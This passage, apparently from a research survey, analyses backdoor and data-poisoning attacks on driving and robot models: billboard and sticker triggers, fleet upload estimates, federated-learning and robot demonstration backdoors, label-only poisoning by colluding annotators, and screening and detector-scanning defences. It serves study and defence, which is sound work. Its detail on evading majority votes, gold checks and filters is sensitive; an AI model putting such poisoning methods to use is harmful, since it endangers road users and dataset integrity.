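*Mirage* used 16 triggered frames, far fewer than the 250 documents that were enough for language models, but the two figures are hard to compare. Parsons and Li started from an already trained detector and passed over the data about 40 times, so the model trained on triggered frames some 640 times. They also had 600 frames from the victim's own dataset to design the trigger. Most importantly, *Mirage* does not test the trigger on an unpoisoned detector, so it is unclear whether the 16 frames planted a backdoor at all.

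In *MOBA*, poisoning 5% of the frames, or about 186, gave the attack a success rate of 70% on VoxelNet and 65% on MVX-Net. Poisoning 10%, or about 371, raised the rates to 90% and 69%, and both exceeded 90% only with 557 poisoned frames. *BadFusion* poisoned about 557 frames in most tests and 742 in some.

All three studies varied the poisoning rate on one dataset of fixed size, so, like most work on images, they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned frames or their share of the dataset. Either way, the attacks in *MOBA* and *BadFusion* need false bounding boxes, which someone who contributes only recordings can't add.

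## Objects placed in the world for vehicle and robot fleets to record

Someone who can't alter a dataset or its labels can still change what the cameras record by placing an object beside a road, which requires no computer access. If the object regularly appears with something that a model is learning to recognise, the model may come to rely on the object, even though every label is correct. The fleet operator must first select the recordings for training, and most operators describe their selection process only in outline.

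### From the road to the training set

Waymo's robotaxis drive millions of miles a week. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers extract relevant recordings, label them automatically, retrain their models and test the result in simulation. A program called the Critic searches the recordings for poor driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company then generates better behaviour for the events the Critic flags and trains on it.

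The electric car maker Rivian works in a similar way. Fortune (2025) quoted its chief executive as saying that a "data policy" on the cars picks out "important and interesting events" for training. Rivian says the cars send these events to its cloud, where software sorts and labels them. People do at least some of the labelling at Tesla, which advertised in 2025 for staff to label images and videos from its cars and from data collectors for its Optimus robot.

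*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent granted by the European Patent Office, describes in more detail how a car could choose what to send. In the patent, Tesla wirelessly sends cars small classifiers that each look for one thing, such as tunnel exits, shopping carts or animals. The patent calls them "trigger classifiers", but they are unrelated to backdoor triggers. Engineers might train one on a hundred or a thousand examples. The classifier turns the output of a middle layer of the network already running in the car into a score, for example between −1 and 1. If the score is above a threshold such as 0.5, the car can upload the recording.

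The company can also set conditions such as the weather, sharp steering, braking, or a driver having just switched off automated driving. It can limit uploads to one every 30 minutes, or to the highest-scoring recording from the same place within ten minutes. Staff then review and annotate the recordings, and the company trains a new model and sends it to the cars. The first application dates from 2018, and a patent describes what a company could do, so Tesla's current practice may differ.

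An outsider can put an object in front of a fleet's cameras but can't know what the operator is looking for in a given month.

### Billboards that matched the traffic lights

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, used a driving simulator to show how correct labels can teach a false association. They trained a traffic-light classifier on 24 lights in one simulated town, using 10,400 images of each colour. It was right 99.57% of the time there but only 65.51% in a second town with 37 lights, so a developer would have good reason to retrain it on images from the second town.

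The attacker in this scenario installs electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights in the second town, or buys advertising space on existing ones. While the car is collecting data, each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. An honest person labels the colour of each light correctly, but the picture predicts the label as well as the light does. After retraining, the attacker changes the pictures so that each billboard shows the animal for a different colour from its light.

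Patel and colleagues also retrained the classifier on unpoisoned images from the second town and tested it with billboards in view. It scored 98.25%, so the billboards alone had little effect on accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the poisoned classifiers after the swap.

| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy, billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, billboards at other lights |
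|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | – |

Three billboards were enough to reduce the classifier's performance by 21 percentage points, and the false association carried over to lights that had no billboard during training. With nine billboards, the retrained classifier did slightly worse under attack than the original did without any retraining.

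With all 37, accuracy was about what guessing among three colours would give. A classifier that always followed the billboards would have scored close to zero, because every billboard in the test contradicted its light, so this one may have used both cues. Patel and colleagues report only its accuracy, not which wrong colours it gave, though some mistakes are much more dangerous than others. In explaining the attack, they describe showing the picture for green at a red light, which could send a car into crossing traffic. But in the test data, the billboards at red lights showed the picture for yellow, and those at yellow lights showed the picture for green.

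Moving the billboards by a few metres for the test made little difference. Accuracy was then 84% with three poisoned lights and 35% with all 37. Other pictures on the billboards worked about as well.

Retraining fewer layers gave some protection. With 18 poisoned lights, a classifier scored 73.7% at those lights when only its last layers, about a fifth of its parameters, were retrained, and 62.4% when every layer was. More retraining strengthens the poison's effect here because the poison is in the retraining data. In the experiments on poisoned backbones, the retraining data was clean, so more retraining weakened the backdoor.

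### One simulated town

The researchers retrained a small classifier with three possible answers, using only images from the second town. There were 12,400 images of each colour, 37,200 in all. If every light supplied an equal number, the three poisoned lights accounted for about 3,000 images, or 8% of the data. An operator that mixed recordings from many cities would dilute the poisoned images far more. Image experiments haven't settled whether dilution would defeat the attack.

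Other parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. The simulated car recorded 60 images a second, so many of the 3,000 were almost identical, and a developer would probably have discarded most of them. The classifier also used the camera's view of the road, including the billboard. A system that first located the traffic light and then processed only a small area around it would have little chance to learn from a billboard. Patel and colleagues don't report how the poisoned classifier performed with the billboards switched off, so it is unclear whether an ordinary test would have revealed the poisoning.

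No later study seems to have placed objects on real roads, let a fleet record them and trained a model on the recordings. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues rated published attacks by how close they had come to a real vehicle. Of the six poisoning attacks they listed, only one, on lane detection, had been tried on a vehicle, and that was a small model vehicle used for testing.

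*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) tested an attack that digitally alters training images so that the model will misclassify a particular real object. For one set of five objects, the attacker had 20 photographs of each, taken in two places, and the attack succeeded on 54.92% of new photographs of the objects. A real object can therefore trigger an error planted by digital poisoning, but the experiment is not evidence that poison placed in the street would reach a training set.

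### How many scenes might reach training

Operators don't publish what share of recordings they upload and label, so any estimate has to use made-up figures. Suppose someone puts the same sticker on 20 genuine speed-limit signs, as in the clean-label version of the stop-sign attack. Fleet vehicles pass each sign 50 times a day for 30 days, for a total of 30,000 passes. If the vehicles upload 1% of the passes, the operator receives 300 scenes. If it labels 10% of those, 30 scenes reach the training set.

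Many of the 30 scenes would be near-duplicates because they show the same signs against the same backgrounds. If every sign is equally likely to appear in each scene, the 30 scenes would show about 16 different signs, so an operator that kept one scene from each place would have about 16 left.

Rules that favour unusual scenes could greatly raise the number. Operators look for such scenes, and Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo said in a 2021 talk, reported by the data-labelling company Scale AI, that developers need to invest in finding examples of rare situations. If the sticker made a scene look unusual enough for the vehicles to upload 10% of passes, and the operator labelled half of those, 1,500 scenes would reach the training set. If the scene looked ordinary, the vehicles might upload only 0.1% of passes.

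| Assumption | Passes uploaded | Uploads labelled | Scenes in training | Scenes left if the operator keeps one per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 10% | 30 | about 16 |
| Rules favour the scene | 10% | 50% | 1,500 | 20 |
| Scene looks ordinary | 0.1% | 10% | 3 | 3 |

Strict deduplication cuts the favourable case from 1,500 scenes to 20, so an attacker facing it would gain more from using more places than from getting more passes. The upload limits in Karpathy's patent would remove far fewer scenes. Fifty passes a day is about one every 29 minutes, so a rule that kept only the best recording from a place every ten minutes would seldom discard anything.

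The attacker's scene would also have to stand out enough for a car to upload it, but not so much that the operator investigates. Operators that select scenes in which the car drove badly may undo the attack. Waymo, for example, trains on improved behaviour for the events that its Critic flags, which would teach the car to deal with the object correctly.

A ten-second clip labelled at ten frames a second has 100 images, so 30 clips would supply 3,000, though most would be close copies. Augmentation can also increase the number of poisoned samples and their effect, according to *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026), which studied public LiDAR datasets for vehicles.

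Thirty scenes would probably not be enough, since Patel and colleagues' three billboards supplied about 3,000 images to a small training set.

Fleets are growing quickly. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that cars using Tesla's supervised driving software were covering about 29 million miles a day by late April 2026, up from 14 million at the start of the year. If an operator uploads and labels the same fractions of its recordings as before, a fleet twice the size sends twice as many recordings of the 20 signs. That would help an attacker whose success depends on the number of poisoned scenes, but not one whose success depends on their share of the data, because the clean recordings double as well.

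### Objects that change the label

When software does the labelling, an object in the road could cause a false label without anyone tampering with the data. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which LiDAR detectors mistook 3D-printed polyhedra for vehicles. If an operator's labelling software made the same mistake, the training data would include these objects labelled as vehicles.

An error in one sensor's data could affect how a model interprets another's. Rivian says the LiDAR on its R2 cars will make them a large "ground truth" fleet for training its driving model, so a mistake in the LiDAR data might train the model to misread camera images. Labelling software is probably harder to fool than a detector in a moving car, however, because it can use a whole recording and doesn't have to work in real time. There seem to be no published tests of this kind of attack.

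Some driving models learn from the route a person drove, which serves as the label. An outsider can't edit the route but could choose where to put an object. If the object were mainly in places where drivers had to brake for some other reason, a model might learn to associate it with braking, much as the classifier associated the dog with a green light.

### Vehicles that send altered recordings

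The owner of a car in the fleet, or someone who has broken into its computer, could alter recordings before the operator receives them. Gupta and Passerone distinguish this access from placing objects in the street, and also mention attackers who intercept the data in transit. Such an attacker could insert a trigger digitally at any size or position, regardless of weather or traffic, and could make the car report that every scene met the conditions for uploading.

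A single car uploading one scene every 30 minutes could send 1,440 in a month, nearly five times the 300 uploads from 20 stickered signs. But 1,440 recordings of the same odd object from one car would stand out. Karpathy describes cars sending the location, time, vehicle type and software version with each recording, which would let the operator compare one car's uploads with those of others, although the intruder might falsify these details too. The operator would still choose which scenes to label and how to label them.

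### Training without collecting the recordings

Federated learning removes that last barrier. Each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the changed weights to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. Keeping the recordings on the vehicles saves bandwidth and protects privacy, but the operator can't inspect them or their labels. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues report in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) that Toyota and Ford are exploring the method. The operators' accounts above describe central training instead.

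Garg and colleagues simulated 40 vehicles learning to predict the path a car should follow, given as 17 points ahead of the car. They used about 72,000 camera images recorded in 14 European countries. In each of 30 rounds, a server picked ten vehicles at random, and each trained on 60 new images. Four of the vehicles were malicious and added a red square to 30% of their images, changing the last five points of the correct path so that the car would turn right.

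On average, one of the ten vehicles in a round was malicious, so 18 of the 600 images were poisoned. Over the whole run, about 540 of 18,000 images were poisoned, or 3%. In the researchers' trials, poisoning too small a share of a vehicle's images had no effect on the model, while poisoning too large a share made the vehicle easy to identify as malicious.

The effect of the trigger is hard to judge from the published scores. Without any defence, the model's average error was 3.19 on clean images and 3.52 on images with the square, a rise of about 10%. The average covers all 17 points on the path, but the attack moved only five, so it understates a turn at the end. But the square might cause some of the rise by itself, and Garg and colleagues give no error for an unpoisoned model on images with the square. They also don't report how often the car would have turned right.

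Their account of the defences is inconsistent. The error rose less when the server rejected updates that did badly on its own test images. They call two such methods effective against the backdoor, but later write that the attack evaded every defence.

They also tried the trigger on a real road. In a photograph taken in Singapore, a person held up a computer screen showing the pattern, and the model predicted a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction. When the researchers edited the person out of the photograph, the predicted path was reasonable. This was a single scene, but the trigger was photographed rather than pasted into the image.

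Ordinary features can serve as triggers, as well as unusual ones like a red square on a street. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gives green cars as an example of this, which researchers call a semantic backdoor. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) reports high success rates for natural triggers such as sunglasses, under five ways of combining the participants' updates. That study was not about driving, and the attacker also shaped the updates to resemble honest ones, which a person who only places objects can't do. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), the trigger was a false position in a vehicle's data, but the model detected threats rather than interpreting camera images.

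### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robot developers teach vision-language-action models from demonstrations, which pair a robot's camera recordings with the movements it made. The movements act as the labels, so whoever contributes a demonstration supplies both the recordings and their labels. This gives a dishonest contributor more power than a car owner has, because no separate annotator adds the labels. Nobody seems to have measured how easily an outsider could add demonstrations to the collections developers use for pretraining. The poisoning experiments start with the poisoned demonstrations already in the training data.

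Several of these attacks use ordinary objects. In *AttackVLA* (2025), the attacker puts an object such as popcorn in view, adds a certain phrase to the instruction, and replaces the robot's movements with a long sequence of the attacker's choosing. The researchers poisoned a small fraction of the demonstrations for each task and ran the attack in simulation and on physical robots. An outsider who could only place the object could not activate this backdoor, because it also needs the phrase.

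*FlowHijack* (2026) uses triggers that fit the scene, such as the state of a background object, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. Triggers in the text instruction worked less well in preliminary trials, apparently because the models respond more strongly to camera images than to small changes in wording.

A very low poisoning rate can be enough if the attacker designs the object. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, a simulated robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered attempts and its normal tasks in 95.2% of clean ones. This test is stricter than that of Zhou and colleagues, who counted any failure as a success for the attacker. But the trigger was a custom object. The researchers optimised its texture, size and position against a frozen copy of the model, and someone would have to manufacture it before it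 could work in a real room.

Visible triggers may also be unreliable outside a simulator. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that changing surroundings make them fragile, and instead uses the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger. It reports success rates above 90% across five models and five real tasks. This trigger doesn't depend on lighting or camera angle, but activating it requires control over the arm's starting position, which a passer-by normally wouldn't have.

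*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) adds a way to keep a backdoor dormant. In its example, a physical trigger makes a small robot arm sorting hazardous waste move away from the item it has approached, then return and continue the task. A suitable instruction suppresses this behaviour even with the trigger in view. A developer who tested the robot with both the trigger and that instruction would find nothing wrong.

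In *AttackVLA* and *FlowHijack*, the attacker changed the robot's movements in the poisoned demonstrations, so neither is a robot version of the billboard attack. A robot version would need unaltered demonstrations in which an object was always present when the operator performed a particular action. This could happen by accident if, for example, a mug stayed on the bench for a whole day of recording. If every demonstration that day was of one task, the model might learn to treat the mug as a cue for that task.

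## Dishonest annotators and altered labels

Annotators can choose labels but usually can't change the data they are labelling. Most research on backdoors assumed that an attacker had to alter images, so a company that collected its own images had some reason to regard outside labelling as safe. In several studies since 2023, researchers have planted backdoors by changing only the labels. They edited their own copies of public datasets, so none of the studies shows whether an annotator could get the same labels past a company's checks.

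### How a recording gets its labels

In a large labelling job, a detector or segmentation model usually proposes boxes or masks first. An annotator then accepts, adjusts or deletes them and adds whatever the model missed. The model often has a backbone trained on web data. If that backbone had a backdoor, the resulting errors would appear in the draft labels, and annotators would have to catch them.

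The operator then pays several people to label each item, or some of the items, and keeps the majority answer. It may also mix in gold-standard items, whose correct labels it already knows, to score each annotator. A reviewer checks a sample of the finished work and sends back batches with too many mistakes. The company that needs the labels often hires a labelling firm, which may pass some of the work to smaller firms or freelancers.

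An annotator can falsify labels only for the items they receive, while a reviewer who makes the final decision can overrule honest annotators. A subcontractor may control every label in a batch, including repeated labels for the same item. *TransCAB* (2022), a study of backdoors in object detectors, lists outsourced annotators and malicious insiders among the people who could tamper with training data. Its example is FLIC, a dataset annotated through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The paper assumes that these people have access but does not measure what they could do with it.

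Annotation work can be easy to get. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, note that workers on Mechanical Turk, where workers are anonymous and anyone willing can take part, labelled ImageNet's more than 14 million images. They argue that a colluding group's false labels could go unnoticed among ordinary mistakes. Sharing or renting accounts would make this easier, because someone who had never passed a platform's checks could work under the name of someone who had.

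Careless labels reach published datasets. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 claim by Surge AI that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions in text was mislabelled. Surge AI sells labelling, so it had a commercial interest in finding errors, and nobody suggested that the errors were deliberate. But if the claim is right, Google's checks missed far more false labels than a backdoor needs.

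### Triggers that the images already contain

An attacker who can't add a sticker needs a trigger that is already in some of the images. Chen and colleagues used a combination of objects to attack multi-label classifiers, which list the objects in a picture without drawing boxes. In COCO, they removed "traffic light" from the labels of images that contained a person, a car and a traffic light. These were about 1,200 images, or 1.5% of the training set. In two smaller collections, they removed "car" from the labels of the 5% of images that contained both a person and a car.

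The poisoned models missed the object in 85% to 96% of test images with the chosen combination. This figure is more reliable than most attack success rates because Chen and colleagues counted only images that an unpoisoned model had labelled correctly, which excludes the 9% to 37% of cases where the unpoisoned models already missed the object. Mean average precision fell by at most 1.5 points.

Shorter combinations worked better. Many images contain part of a long combination, and their correct labels teach the model to keep reporting the object.

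Anyone can set off this attack, a weakness it shares with the umbrella attack. People and cars appear in a large share of the street scenes that have a traffic light, so a vehicle with this backdoor would often miss traffic lights. A developer who tested traffic light detection separately would soon notice. When other researchers repeated the attack on the two smaller collections, average precision for the affected class was only about 73% to 75%, compared with more than 93% for their own method.

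Ordinary classifiers give one answer per picture, so a combination of labels can't serve as the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a property of the image instead. For example, if every picture taken on a cloudy day has the same false label, the model may learn to associate clouds with that label. In the experiments, the property was a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small square at the bottom right corner. The researchers labelled the 5% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest sums as frogs.

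The model classified test images that naturally had a high sum as frogs 89.9% of the time. When the researchers slightly changed the corner of other images to raise the sum, the rate was only 48.2%. An attacker relying on naturally high sums would have to wait for an image that has one.

Jha and colleagues wanted to plant a trigger that the training images did not contain at all. Their method, FLIP, first trains models on conventionally poisoned images and records how the weights change. It then searches for labels that make clean images push the weights in nearly the same direction. For one training step, the search reduces

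‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where θ is the weights before the step, θ′ the weights after a step on the poisoned images, and φ′ the weights after a step on clean images with the candidate labels. The attacker finally changes the labels for which the search most strongly prefers a wrong class.

With 1,000 false labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000, the model labelled 99.4% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture. With 300, the rate was 54.9%. Even with 1,500 false labels, the rate was only 69.5% for a different network design and 29.9% for a trigger of three altered pixels.

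Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the wave experiment with 1,500 false labels and got 99.7%, close to the original 99.8%. With a black-and-white corner patch they reached only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% Jha and colleagues had reported. Their patch changed nine pixels, whereas the original put one in each corner, which may account for some of the gap.

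FLIP is also demanding for an annotator to carry out. Before labelling anything, the attacker needs images from the training set and has to train at least one poisoned model and run the search. Jha and colleagues trained 50 such models for their main results, but found that a single one worked nearly as well. The trigger is a pattern that covers the whole picture, and somebody would have to add it to the camera's output.

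### Fifty false labels

If 5% of the training images contain a natural trigger, about 5% of ordinary test images will too, and the model will mislabel many of them. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare but easy to learn. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image-generating network to find one. The network learns to draw each picture with and without some natural-looking feature, such as a background colour, while a second network learns to tell the two versions apart. The second network then scores the real training images, and the attacker falsifies the labels of those that show the feature most clearly.

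Across six datasets, relabelling 0.5% of the images gave an average attack success rate of 92.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.1% of the images, or 50, was enough for a 98.5% success rate. Relabelling 50 images in CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has ten times as many classes, gave a 45.9% success rate.

Xu and colleagues activated the backdoor by having their network redraw each test image with the feature, so these rates apply to attacks where the attacker can edit the picture. The rates don't measure how often a real scene with the same background colour would cause the error.

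| Source | Task and dataset | Images selected for false labels | Share of training images | Trigger at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | listing objects, COCO | about 1,200 | 1.5% | objects in the scene | 89.1–96.1% |
| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | classification, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5% | natural corner pixels | 89.9% |
| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | classification, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5% | altered corner pixels | 48.2% |
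| Jha and colleagues | classification, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2% | added wave pattern | 99.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | classification, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | image redrawn by software | 98.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | drawing boxes, COCO | 1,779 | 1.5% | real person under an umbrella | 95.4–99.7% |

Of these attacks, only the umbrella attack on detectors uses real objects in front of a real camera. Its 1,779 images contain 3,645 pairs of a person and an umbrella, so an annotator would have to falsify about two boxes per image. Zhao and colleagues also falsified the umbrella's label along with the person's. YOLOv3 then reported both as the wrong objects in 99.99% of video frames on average, and missed both in 95.4%.

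A dishonest annotator could need less effort to poison driving data. Annotators often follow one object through a whole clip, so leaving out a person once could remove that person from 100 nearly identical frames.

There is little evidence on falsified segmentation masks. Xu and colleagues falsified 1% of the masks in a general photograph collection, which reduced the squared error between the model's output and the attacker's intended output from 1.207 for a clean model to 0.303. The error on clean images hardly changed. Squared error doesn't show whether a whole car or pedestrian would disappear from the mask.

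### Why random mistakes do less harm

Large models generally tolerate random labelling mistakes well, because the mistakes don't favour any one wrong class. If annotators mislabel half the images in a ten-class dataset, choosing the wrong class at random, half the pictures of trucks are still labelled "truck" and each wrong class gets only about 5.6% of them, so "truck" is still by far the best guess. In a label-only backdoor, the wrong labels all name the same class, and a visible feature predicts which images have them.

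This also weakens methods designed for noisy labels. Xu and colleagues tested five such training methods, and their attack still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. They also tried CleanLab, which finds random labelling errors by looking for labels in which a trained model has little confidence. But the model had learned the feature that predicted the poisoned labels, so it was as confident about them as about the clean ones.

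### The arithmetic of three votes

Repeated labelling is a better protection than its cost might suggest. Suppose a share m of annotators collude, the operator assigns three annotators to each item at random, and the majority decides. A false label wins if exactly two of the three are colluders, which has probability 3m²(1 − m), or if all three are, which has probability m³. The total is

3m² − 2m³.

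At m = 5%, the probability that a majority of three votes gives the false label is 0.725%. Of 1,000 items with the chosen feature, about 7 would get the false label, compared with 50 if one annotator labelled each item and about one with five votes. An operator can save money by asking for the third vote only when the first two differ, without changing the probability.

The other 993 items also work against the attacker, because they show the feature with correct labels and so train the model to ignore it. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* reports that such contradictory images weaken the backdoor, which suggests that even 50 false labels against 950 correct ones might achieve little.

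One experiment suggests that falsified labels can work even when other labels contradict them. Xu and colleagues let the attacker see only 10% of the training images and falsify the labels of some of them. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, although the remaining 90% presumably included correctly labelled images with the same feature. With the same access, FLIP succeeded 20.4% and 1.3% of the time. A labelling firm that handled a tenth of a dataset would be in a similar position if nobody repeated its work.

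### When the votes are not independent

The formula fails if annotators can choose their tasks. On a marketplace with 1,000 workers, 50 colluders could label only items with the chosen feature. To win the vote on all 1,000 such items, they would need two labels on each, a total of 2,000, or 40 per colluder. Even if honest workers got to most of the items first and the colluders supplied only 30% of the labels, about 216 items would still end up with the false label.

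Extra accounts have a similar effect. In a team of 20 people with one account each, one dishonest member can never win a vote alone. If that person holds two of the 20 accounts, both will be among the three chosen for about 1.6% of items. Someone who could also choose the tasks could use both accounts on the same items and win every one of those votes.

Subcontracting can remove the protection of majority voting entirely. If a labelling firm gives 5% of its batches to a dishonest subcontractor who supplies all three votes on each item, 50 of the 1,000 items get the false label, the same number as if each item had been labelled only once.

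Annotators who merely approve an automatic label don't provide independent votes either. Suppose software proposes false labels and three honest annotators review each one. If each annotator approves 30% of them without looking closely, a majority will approve 216 in 1,000. If each approves 90%, a majority will approve 972. A backdoor in the model that proposes the labels could therefore produce thousands of false labels even if every annotator is honest.

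Automatic labels can also expose a dishonest annotator. If the software correctly draws a box around a pedestrian, an annotator who wants to leave the pedestrian unlabeled has to delete the box. If the platform records edits, its records would show one account repeatedly deleting high-confidence boxes.

### What routine checks would notice

Gold-standard items are good at finding people who click at random, but they can miss a dishonest worker who falsifies only a few labels. Suppose an operator hides 50 of them among 1,000 items. A careless worker who gets a fifth of the labels wrong would fail about ten. A dishonest worker who falsifies only scenes with a feature found in 1.5% of images would fail fewer than one on average and have a 47% chance of failing none. The dishonest worker's average score would be 98.5%, probably better than that of many honest workers.

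The operator could choose gold items to cover unusual scenes, but doesn't know which scene the attacker has chosen. Covering every pair of COCO's 80 classes just once would take 3,160 items, and each annotator would see only a few of them.

Agreement scores, which record how often annotators give the same answer, have the same weakness. An annotator who falsifies 1.5% of their labels lowers their agreement with honest colleagues by at most 1.5 percentage points. Colluders also agree with each other on the false labels, which can raise their scores. An operator would be more likely to notice the collusion if it listed disagreements by scene and by pair of accounts, because the same two accounts would keep outvoting a third on the same kind of picture.

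For bounding boxes, the result depends on how closely two annotators' boxes must match. If an operator accepts boxes that overlap by half, a box with three-quarters of the correct width and height would pass, because it covers 56% of the correct area. The painted-plate attack on LiDAR detectors relied on boxes that were too small in this way.

False labels are easier to spot when a reviewer checks one class at a time. Dey and Islam found that in one FLIP label set, 1,209 of the 1,500 false labels were "deer". Those labels make up only about 2.4% of the whole dataset but about a fifth of the images labelled as deer, so a reviewer who looked at 20 of those images would expect to find about four that weren't deer. The corner-pixel attack would be even easier to spot, because nearly a third of the images labelled as frogs would show something else.

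Xu and colleagues needed 50 images on CIFAR-10, which lowers the share to about 1% of the target class. A reviewer who found one or two would have no reason to think they were deliberate.

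## What filtering, testing and retraining can catch

Published hashes, delayed snapshots and repeated labelling keep some poisoned samples out of a dataset. To deal with the samples that get in anyway, a developer can screen the data before training, examine the finished model, or retrain it on trusted data.

### Screening the data

Duplicate removal would have caught almost all of the identical pictures in Carlini and colleagues' CLIP experiment. It does little against a sticker that appears in 300 photographs, because the photographs as a whole don't resemble one another.

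Image-caption agreement filters, which drop pairs with low CLIP similarity scores, usually let clean-label samples through. LAION filtered its pairs before publishing the index, so images substituted later go unchecked unless the user runs the filter again after downloading.

Other methods look for samples with unusual features. In a labelled dataset, a developer can check each class for images whose features differ from the rest. Captioned web images have no classes, and these methods often fail when poisoned samples make up only 0.01% of the data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that general-purpose methods for finding outliers work better on the captioned images used to train CLIP models.

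These methods compare how crowded the surroundings of each sample are. Let d(q) be the distance from sample q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the model's features. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues used is

score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. If its k-th neighbour is twice as far away as is usual for the images around it, it scores about 2. Poisoned images had much sparser surroundings than clean ones, so they scored high.

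This is one of the few detection methods that researchers have tested at a very low poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues used Carlini and Terzis's set-up, with about 300 poisoned pairs. They report that the screen is highly accurate and can process all of Conceptual Captions 3M in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. That time presumably excludes training the CLIP model that supplies the features. An attack on a larger dataset could have a far lower poisoning rate, as the one on LAION-400M did.

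The score would miss identical copies if the search covered the whole dataset, because each copy's nearest neighbours would be other copies at zero distance. Removing duplicates catches these copies. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many established screening methods work when the attacker reuses the same patch, but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image.

Huang and colleagues also found a backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions data that nobody seems to have planted. A popular model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP had learned it. Such backdoors can undermine filters that use CLIP models to score how well captions match images. If a CLIP model has learned to associate a patch with the word "apple", it will give a patched picture with an apple caption a high score, and the filter will favour the poisoned pair.

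### Screening 400 million images

Suppose a developer screens 400 million web images, of which 1,000 are poisoned. The filter catches 99% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags 990 poisoned images and about 400,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 400 is poisoned. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the filter could flag only about one clean image in 400,000.

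The developer of a web dataset can discard everything the filter flags, losing 0.1% of the data. Checking the flagged images by hand, at ten seconds each, would take more than 1,100 hours.

Ten poisoned images would remain, far fewer than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used, but an attacker could plant more. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 40,000 LAION images. About 400 of those would get past such a filter, although most would probably have captions of no use to the attacker. A catch rate of 99% is also generous, because researchers measure such rates on attacks they know. An attacker who can run the same filter can test samples first and plant only those that pass.

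For fleet data, by contrast, checking flagged scenes is better than discarding them. With the same filter, an operator screening ten million recorded scenes would wrongly flag about 10,000. Checking these at a minute each takes about 170 hours, which is manageable for a large operator. Discarding them could make the vehicle less safe, because an outlier filter flags unusual scenes, which operators collect on purpose. If 5,000 of the ten million scenes showed a person in a wheelchair crossing the road, the filter could flag every one of them and still have an average false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

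### Examining a finished detector

A developer who has only the finished model can search it for a backdoor trigger. Search software adjusts a small patch until adding it to pictures makes the model label pedestrians as cars, for example. If the patch does this reliably, the model may have a backdoor, and the patch may resemble the attacker's trigger. The object-detection dataset COCO has 80 classes, which give 6,320 possible changes from one class to another, so search methods for detectors need shortcuts.

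ODSCAN, one such method, caught none of the 216 backdoored detectors that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). Each backdoor affected the whole scene, by giving all objects one class, making them all vanish or filling the picture with false ones. ODSCAN looks for a different kind of backdoor, in which a patch of one solid colour changes one particular class into another. The result is therefore weak evidence about backdoors in which a sticker affects only stop signs.

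Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, make a similar objection to trigger searches. The searches assume that the attacker has chosen one class to attack, but BadDet and BadDet+ can affect objects of any class.

Wang and colleagues propose DistScan, a method for finding backdoors in object detectors without guessing the trigger. An object detector first produces many candidate boxes, then removes weak and overlapping ones. In an unpoisoned detector, the mix of classes among the initial candidates is close to the mix in the training labels. Backdoor training shifts the candidate mix, even on pictures without the trigger. Attacks that relabel objects make the attacker's class more common among the candidates, and attacks that hide a class make that class rarer.

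The developer runs the detector on a few hundred clean images and counts the classes of all candidates with a confidence of at least 0.0005. Let P be the class shares among the candidates, Q the shares in the training labels, and M the average of the two. The difference is

D = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

which is zero when the two mixes are the same. If D exceeds a threshold, the developer treats the detector as backdoored.

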